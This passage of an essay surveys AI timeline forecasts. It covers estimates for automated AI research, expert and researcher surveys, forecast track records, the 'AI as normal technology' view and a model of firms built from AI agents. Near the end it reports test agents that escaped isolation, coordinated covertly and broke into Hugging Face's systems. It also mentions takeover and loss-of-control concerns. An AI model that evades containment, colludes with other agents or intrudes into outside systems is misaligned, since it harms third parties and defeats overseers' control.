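For the filtered model, the team ran many simulations with different inputs and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method gives because the simulations include further automation and usually start with better research taste. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise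 in most of the simulations kept by the first filter.

February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. If a model gave a low probability to what then happened, the few simulations that matched the evidence may have done so for the wrong reasons, and filtering out the rest can't fix a mistake in the model's structure. The team looked for the source of its error but reached no strong conclusion.

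Taking everything into account, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the team is calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For a reader who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028, the 35–65% range falls to roughly 25–45%.

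Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Since many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, their agreement adds little independent support.

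### Whether the loop accelerates

Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a *software-only singularity*, meaning that AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson is unsure that this will happen. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong new evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

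Suppose AI ability doubles in twelve months. If the better AI then cuts the time for each further doubling by a quarter, the next three take nine months, about seven and about five. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds research labour, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson looks for the answer in three links:

- **From ability to labour.** A moderate rise in ECI recently brought a large rise in useful research labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
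- **From labour to research effort.** Progress roughly doubled in speed through extra labour, without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Such a shortage could still arise later, and some algorithms may only reveal their value in larger training runs.
- **From effort to ability.** Some recent gains came from AI progress being easier than before, so he considers this link a little stronger.

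The second link depends on Davidson's disputed assumption that labour accelerated while computing power stayed on trend. Tadepalli replies that METR's report discounted faster growth in computing for training, but not in computing for experiments, and that a company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more of it. By the calculation he uses, doubling the usual amount of experimental computing would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If Anthropic did expand experimental computing, the past year is weaker evidence of how much labour alone can speed up progress.

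Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated further. That speedup would bring later milestones closer, but TED-AI would not arrive within months of SAR.

### How much rests on one company

Nearly all the November methods take their main input from Anthropic, through METR's report or the company's own surveys and charts. They extend trends at most a couple of years old. An error in the estimate of Anthropic's recent progress would therefore move most of the dates in the same direction, so their clustering around late 2027 is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

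METR's estimate is also wide. The organisation would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, with the same 80% due to AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, which is what the team assumed for May. Yet between August and November, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. A forecast that one uncertain report can move by more than two years could move back just as far after the next report.

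Mowshowitz thinks many people reacted late, and could have changed their minds months earlier if they had believed the labs' reports about their own work. Tadepalli thinks they reacted too strongly, and points to Google DeepMind. Its latest Gemini models caught up with their rivals on public tests, although its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI labour already decided who was ahead, he would have expected DeepMind to fall further behind. This is suggestive at best, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have stronger unreleased models.

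### From AI research to other professions

If SAR arrives in 2027, automated researchers would still have to produce systems that beat experts in law, medicine and accountancy to reach TED-AI within the year. Mowshowitz expects this to follow quickly, since a company with SAR can use it to build better AI of any kind. Amodei offers some support in his June essay, where he points to gains in finance, law and biology similar to those in coding. Tadepalli objects that METR measured only progress in AI research, so its report should not change the mind of anyone who thinks other fields have their own obstacles.

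One such obstacle is the difficulty of checking the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to verify is about 20 times as long as on METR's test tasks. Its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, the time horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The same models thus do far better when a computer can check the answer, and AI developers can also train them on enormous numbers of such tasks.

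An accountant can check whether her reconciliations balance. But her advice on whether a client should sell the business may take five years to prove right or wrong, and may depend on a family quarrel that the client never mentioned.

The counter-argument is that AI research also includes work of this kind. Nobody can tell immediately whether an experiment deserves a month of a company's computing power, and a true SAR would have to make that judgement as well as the best people. Whatever taught it to do so might also work for legal strategy or business advice. Halstead's mention in the August update of early results from P-Zero Research is relevant here, because those results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. However, P-Zero tested it on tasks with verifiable answers, so the results don't show how well AI judges when nobody can check the answer.

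## The case that it is more likely decades away

The forecasts that cluster around late 2027 come from a few people who follow the leading labs closely. Researchers who ask hundreds or thousands of people similar questions usually get answers in the 2040s or 2050s.

### What a standing panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

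In the panel's eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%. For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If it rises evenly from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, it reaches that level in about 2057, though this date is an illustration and the panel did not give it.

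The experts also estimated AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, they gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Levels 9 and 10, which roughly match Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, total 35%. The panel therefore seems to think AI is more likely to transform society by 2040 than to meet the definition of AGI by then. Part of the gap may be because the impact figures are means and the AGI figures are medians.

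You might expect economists to be the doubters and industry staff the enthusiasts. In the first three surveys, however, the institute compared the different kinds of expert 408 times and found significant differences in only 32 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The disagreement is among people in the same field. For example, the most confident quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less. (These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.)

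### Why the panel's dates are so late

The definition of AGI partly explains the later dates. It requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets that standard. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, AI meets the standard in none of them in 2029, and the number remaining then halves every three years. AI would meet the standard in half the occupations by 2032 and 90% by 2039, but not in the last one until about 2052. With these invented numbers, a forecaster could believe both that AI will be able to do most cognitive work in the 2030s and that AGI will arrive after 2050. The gap would shrink if one general advance enabled AI to meet the standard in the last fifty occupations at the same time.

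The panel's question is also about when specialists agree that AGI has arrived. If it arrived in 2040 and they argued about it for five years, the correct answer would be 2045.

The panellists give different written reasons even when their forecasts agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on the fourth survey, some attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. If they are right, funding for larger training runs could run out. Others expect better AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without adding staff. The median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists attribute this drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

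Another reason to expect a long wait is that fields other than AI research have their own obstacles, such as a lack of data. Tadepalli raised this point about the step from SAR to TED-AI. A forecaster who takes it seriously could accept every recent measurement of progress inside the labs and still keep a forecast date in the 2050s.

### A disputed question about 2030

One of the panel's best-known results came from a question that has been badly reported. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the first surveys, lays out the three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 that experts read. In the "slow" one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The "moderate" one is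 in between.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, and that panellists could not choose anything slower. A researcher on the project replied that the question was which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered slower outcomes. Some panellists had thought the slow scenario was already here.

A second, more damaging objection was that the institute had misdescribed its result. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid might give the same answer, despite having a very different belief about the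 future.

The institute corrected both the white paper and the launch post. The post now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match. The blogger titotal seems to have played a large part in persuading the institute to make the corrections. The AGI question does not have this fault, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

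### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. In each round, respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
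| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two dates come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which reported preliminary results. Grace and colleagues later described the 2023 date as thirteen years earlier than the previous one, which puts the 2022 figure at 2060. With either 2022 figure, the forecast changed little over six years, then moved more than a decade earlier in about one year. ChatGPT was released between the second and third surveys.

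A fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. The title of AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, goes on to call advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents answered almost two years ago, so their views may have changed since.

The wording of the question affects the forecast dates more than the year of the survey does. In 2023, the date for occupations was almost seventy years later than the date for tasks, and the occupations question had also produced much later dates in 2016. The headline dates in the table exclude the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting both ends of such a range instead of a single median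 year.

Even the answers within one survey are hard to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including an AI researcher's, by 2047. For both to hold, the chance of AI being able to do the researcher's job would have to rise from 10% to at least 50% in four years. This inconsistency makes the survey weak evidence for any particular year, though it is still good evidence that specialists disagree.

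In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both dates about two years later than their forecasts a year earlier. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters using the same definition gave a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. People who choose to spend their time on AI tend to give earlier dates, and nobody knows how much of the difference comes from knowledge rather than enthusiasm.

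### How the forecasts have held up

The target dates for some of these groups' shorter-term predictions have now passed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about eighteen months of these predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel, and he also scored his own forecasts.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
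| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
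| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI researchers had expected such a success almost three decades later. The panel's experts did slightly better. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's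 former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also tended to think of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when low scores tend to grow exponentially. A score that starts at 5% and doubles every six months reaches 40% in eighteen months. A forecaster who saw it rise from 5% to 10% and assumed it would keep gaining five points every six months would expect only 20%.

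Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. His median forecast of $225 billion in AI industry revenue for the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

Other evaluations found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two others. The forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and many had thought labs would be reluctant to publish high scores. These were mostly the same kinds of test as Todd's, but Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was already too low by the end of 2025, so some groups evidently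 predicted the trend better than others.

A few of the misses are also less dramatic than they look. The hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro had only fifteen problems when GPT-5.2 was tested, so each was worth almost seven points. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any earlier model but only two more than all of them together.

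### Which forecasters did best

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what those company heads expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds a much worse record for prominent predictions. Of the five it could settle by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

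The two conclusions are compatible. In the ledger, a prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss. The sample is also very small and consists of the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest.

Superforecasters have forecast AI poorly, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about as accurate as subject experts across 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, on subjects including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Superforecasters have also raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as experts have. Between the panel's first and eighth surveys, their average forecast for 2040 rose by 0.39 of a level on Silver's scale. When the panel asked for the year AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030.

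AI researchers' forecasts have been more accurate in some surveys than in others. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But in 2022, researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

### Whether short-run mistakes discredit a long-run date

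Someone who expects AI to do most cognitive work only by the 2050s can accept all these errors. Benchmarks consist of set questions with known answers, and developers can measure their progress on them every day. A job also includes working out what the question is, and finding out years later whether the answer was any good. Forecasters could therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks and still be right about when it will do most cognitive work.

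An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The oldest failed forecast in AI Forecast Ledger's collection was also an overestimate, and it concerned a whole occupation rather than a test. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

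Forecasting specialists also disagree about whether a test result shows that AI equals people at their own job. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up with top human forecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models had kept improving and answering new questions. Their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about test results in other jobs.

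One weakness in this defence is that superforecasters underestimated revenue, which is an economic measure. By July, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year, presumably because they found the systems useful outside of tests. But that is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so it is compatible with small effects on GDP.

The forecasts have also tended to move earlier. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give that date now. AI researchers' dates have moved closer in every round, and the typical date on Metaculus fell from fifty years away in 2020 to five years away about four years later. The Metaculus date has recently moved later, so the trend can't simply be extrapolated. Still, the panel last gave its AGI date in the spring of 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's November report on Anthropic,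 so its next date is more likely to be earlier than later.

How far an AI solution to a Millennium problem should move a reader's forecast depends on how likely the solution was under each view the reader considered. Suppose a reader gives 80% to a "slow" view, on which AI had a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% to a "fast" view, on which it had a 60% chance. After the solution, multiplying each view's probability by the chance of a solution under that view gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the slow view and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the fast view. The reader should now give the slow view 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40%, half of what it had before. But if the slow view had always included rapid progress in mathematics, and predicted slow progress only in offices, hospitals and courts, the chance of a solution would have been 60% under that view too, and the result would not count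 against it.

Few people wrote down in advance which of these slow views they held. No one can yet check, either, whether the most accurate forecasters over two years are also the most accurate over ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists this as an open question, which the institute hopes to start answering when the tournament's 2030 predictions come due.

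## The case that adoption, not ability, sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI's abilities may keep improving fast but that its effects on work will still take decades. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too. They expect AI to bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but they don't expect that change to follow quickly from laboratory advances.

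### From invention to reorganised work

Their argument has four stages, which they adapted from the theory of how innovations spread. The AI examples below come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Large language models | Research |
| Innovation | Motors that a factory could buy | An AI code editor | Turning a method into a reliable product |
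| Early adoption | A motor in place of the steam engine | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | A factory designed around many small motors | Software tailored to each person | Changing organisations, laws and habits |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shaft, which brought little advantage, according to an O'Reilly interview about the *AI as Normal Technology* framework. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Managers had to learn to plan production differently, and workers had to learn new jobs. A wiki summary of the framework dates the motors to the 1880s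 and the productivity gains to the 1920s.

That forty-year delay doesn't carry over directly to offices. Part of it came from steam engines and buildings that still had years of use left, whereas an accounting practice can subscribe to a new model in minutes. The order of events is a more useful comparison. Buying the technology brought small gains, and the large ones came only after people redesigned the work.

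Redesign can also stall for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other outside constraints delay the rest.

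### What a billion users shows

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access to AI is different from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, it took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a forty-hour week.

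All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and the number of users has since grown a great deal. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users. ChatGPT kept growing after it had run out of curious early users, though the guide might have led a reader to expect its growth to level off. But someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who hands over all her coding.

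But the example of the reasoning models also shows that some of what looks like slow human learning is a product problem that a developer can fix in one release. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically when to reason, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

### No milestone that ends work

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that jobs will change radically, but no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. An earlier essay on the same site, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion proved that the bomb worked and immediately changed world politics. The essay argues that AGI has no such clear threshold, and that crossing whatever line people draw would have no immediate effect.

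Narayanan gave his reasons more fully in a later post responding to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated. He expects that AI could take over every task in most cognitive jobs without a sudden break. People can hand work to AI if they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. They would still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. For the accountant, this might mean noticing that a client's odd payment is connected to his recent divorce.

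Narayanan's argument gives a reason to expect some human work in every office, but it's little help in predicting how many people will do it. Suppose the work between tasks takes up a tenth of an accountant's hours and AI does the rest. One accountant can then serve ten times as many clients, so a practice with ten accountants still needs them all only if it finds ten times as much business.

Narayanan allows for one exception, recursive self-improvement, and he has given it more prominence over time. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself. In Seoul, Narayanan said he defends the whole framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the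 past. He isn't very worried about that possibility. But in the later post he describes a fully closed loop, with no people involved, as the point where humans could lose control, and he argues that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027. The two camps therefore now disagree largely about whether AI could then keep improving itself without people, and whether such self-improvement could overcome the limits that insurers, regulators and clients place on AI's use.

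### Why firms of people can beat a better AI

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also start by asking why very capable AI has hardly changed the economy. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded. They think tests that compare one AI with one person measure the wrong thing, because the competitors in a market are organisations.

The team tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and economics. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they gain nothing from this kind of matching.

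The accompanying working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), turns the idea into a mathematical model that separates *competence*, meaning skill at particular tasks, from *coordination*, the ability to work well with others. In its worked example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both, but they help a team work together better.

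A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which heavily penalises a weak spot. A firm of coders has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Coders earn 1.49 each in a firm of their own and 4.13 in a mixed one, without getting any better at coding. (The unit of pay is the cost of running one copy of the AI.)

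For a firm with m workers and average coordination c, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed, and it grows with the size of the firm as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is six members. At 0.90 the best size would be about 16, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Competence does not appear in this formula, so making a firm's workers better at their tasks raises its output without changing its best size.

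### The four regimes

In the example, any firm can rent copies of an AI. Firms sell to a large market, which can absorb almost any amount of output, and to a niche market, which can absorb only a limited amount. Imas and colleagues then work out what happens at four levels of AI ability.

| Regime | What AI can do | AI firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Matches the average person at tasks and coordination | About seven copies each | All keep their jobs, at lower pay |
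| Supercompetent AI | Beats everyone at every task, but coordinates no better | Still about seven copies | Specialists serve the niche market, and coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordinates above the threshold of 1, with modest task skills | One giant firm supplies the large market | Specialists keep jobs in the niche market, and some coordinators lose theirs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beats everyone at tasks and coordinates above the threshold | One giant firm supplies the large market | Specialists keep jobs in the niche market, and coordinators lose theirs |

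In the model, pay falls well before anyone loses a job. With minimal AGI, specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Before AI, specialists were scarce and buyers wanted more than they could produce, but anyone can rent another copy of an AI. Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. The fall is less bad for specialists than it looks, because by the model's formula the price of what they make also drops by about a third. They could buy roughly as much of their own product as before, but less of anything whose price stayed the same.

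新智元 presents the coordinators as the surprise winners of the supercompetent regime, where they become the best-paid people in the economy. But they earn 0.48 in that regime, 80% less than before AI. The specialists earn 0.39, 91% less than before.

### What the model assumes

Whether wages fall before jobs do depends on how little people will work for. In the main example, people can get 0.25 by staying out of these firms, so they accept almost any pay cut. When Imas and colleagues raise that figure to 1, jobs disappear too. If AI gets better at tasks, mixed firms gradually let specialists go. If it gets better at coordination, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI's score reaches about 0.85, well before the score of 1 at which giant firms appear. In a country with a high minimum wage or generous benefits, employment could therefore fall as early as pay does.

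The model also makes some large simplifications:

- People's skills and numbers are fixed, so nobody retrains.
- There is only one kind of AI, and firms can rent any number of copies at a constant price.
- Firms compete freely and make no profit.
- The economy moves straight to its new state, with no delay for redesigning work, winning over customers or changing laws.

Imas and colleagues call the output formula a little ad hoc and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to stop a single firm from taking over a real market.

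Because the model has no delays, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it first seems to. Both theories explain why AI's high test scores have changed so little. But Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles lie outside AI, in workplaces and legislatures, while coordination is an ability that a lab could train. If weak coordination is the main obstacle, one good training run might remove much of it.

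Current agents are some way from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raises output by only 39% to 60%. They warn that these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which was the main attraction of using 64 copies of Claude on Bun. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who credits less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

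One piece of their evidence supports the opposite conclusion. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated improvised a message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. It was certainly a failure of control, but hundreds of agents organised a joint break-in on their own initiative, so they can evidently coordinate when they have a common aim.

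### AI that does the work of adoption

Much of adoption is cognitive work. Somebody has to study how an office operates, connect the new system to the old ones, rewrite procedures and train the staff. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this. If AI can do most cognitive work, it should be able to do these engineers' work too, so improvements in ability would also speed up adoption.

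In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says he has not yet heard a reason why AI could not do any given thing a person can, including managing other AIs. He suggests that developers could pay people for recordings of their work and train AI on them. This could even teach AI the work between tasks that Narayanan describes, since nobody would have to write it down first. It would work less well for judgements whose results take years to appear, because a recording shows what an expert did but not whether it was right.

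Other obstacles involve getting permission. In the accountant's practice, an AI agent could digitise the paper records in a week and draft everything the insurer asks for, but the insurer would still have to decide whether to cover the model's errors. If half of the practice's four-year delay were work and half were waiting for other people's decisions, infinitely fast agents would cut it to two years, which is much faster than electrification but still much slower than a software update.

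New firms can avoid some of the waiting, because they have no old procedures to replace and no partners to persuade. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes companies of AI copies that instantly share everything they learn, with far larger workforces than any company has today. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents might lower coordination costs enough for one firm to expand into many markets. AI would then spread as customers switched suppliers. In the Imas model, this switching drives all-human firms out of business without their ever having used AI, and specialists lose their jobs all at once.

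This reply is strongest where anyone may set up in business and buyers care only about the result, as with translation or small software projects. It is much weaker in medicine, law and auditing, where the state decides who may practise and someone must be held responsible for mistakes. AI will therefore probably be adopted many years earlier in some occupations than in others, and a single date for its adoption would leave out most of what a worker needs to know.

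*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another blog reply, objects to the historical comparison. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electric motors could not help plan the factories built around them, so the forty-year delay is weak evidence about a technology that can help plan its own use.

### What each side expects by the end of 2029

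Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe future years in detail. When the AI 2027 team asked them in 2025 what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. Imas and colleagues make no dated predictions. The entries below are therefore inferences from each argument.

| | Outside obstacles set the pace | Coordination sets the pace | AI does the work of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a lab automates its own research in 2027 | No sudden job losses elsewhere | Little change unless agents also coordinate better | Large losses in other professions by 2029 |
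| Earliest sign | People in the same jobs do different tasks | Specialists' pay falls while their numbers hold steady | New firms with hardly any staff win customers from old ones |
| Size of firms | Changes slowly | Smaller at first, then suddenly much larger in big markets | AI-run firms grow quickly |
| Time from a new ability to its widespread use | Stays at many years | No prediction | Shrinks with each generation of models |

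Economic growth would also help to distinguish between the views. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the substantial one, GDP is 8% higher by 2030 and cognitive employment is 4% lower. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

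Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with the modest path and perhaps the substantial one, since they place their expectations for labour at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. They would find the extreme path very hard to explain. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the IMF's October meeting in Bangkok to expect significant and rapid change, in a speech published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

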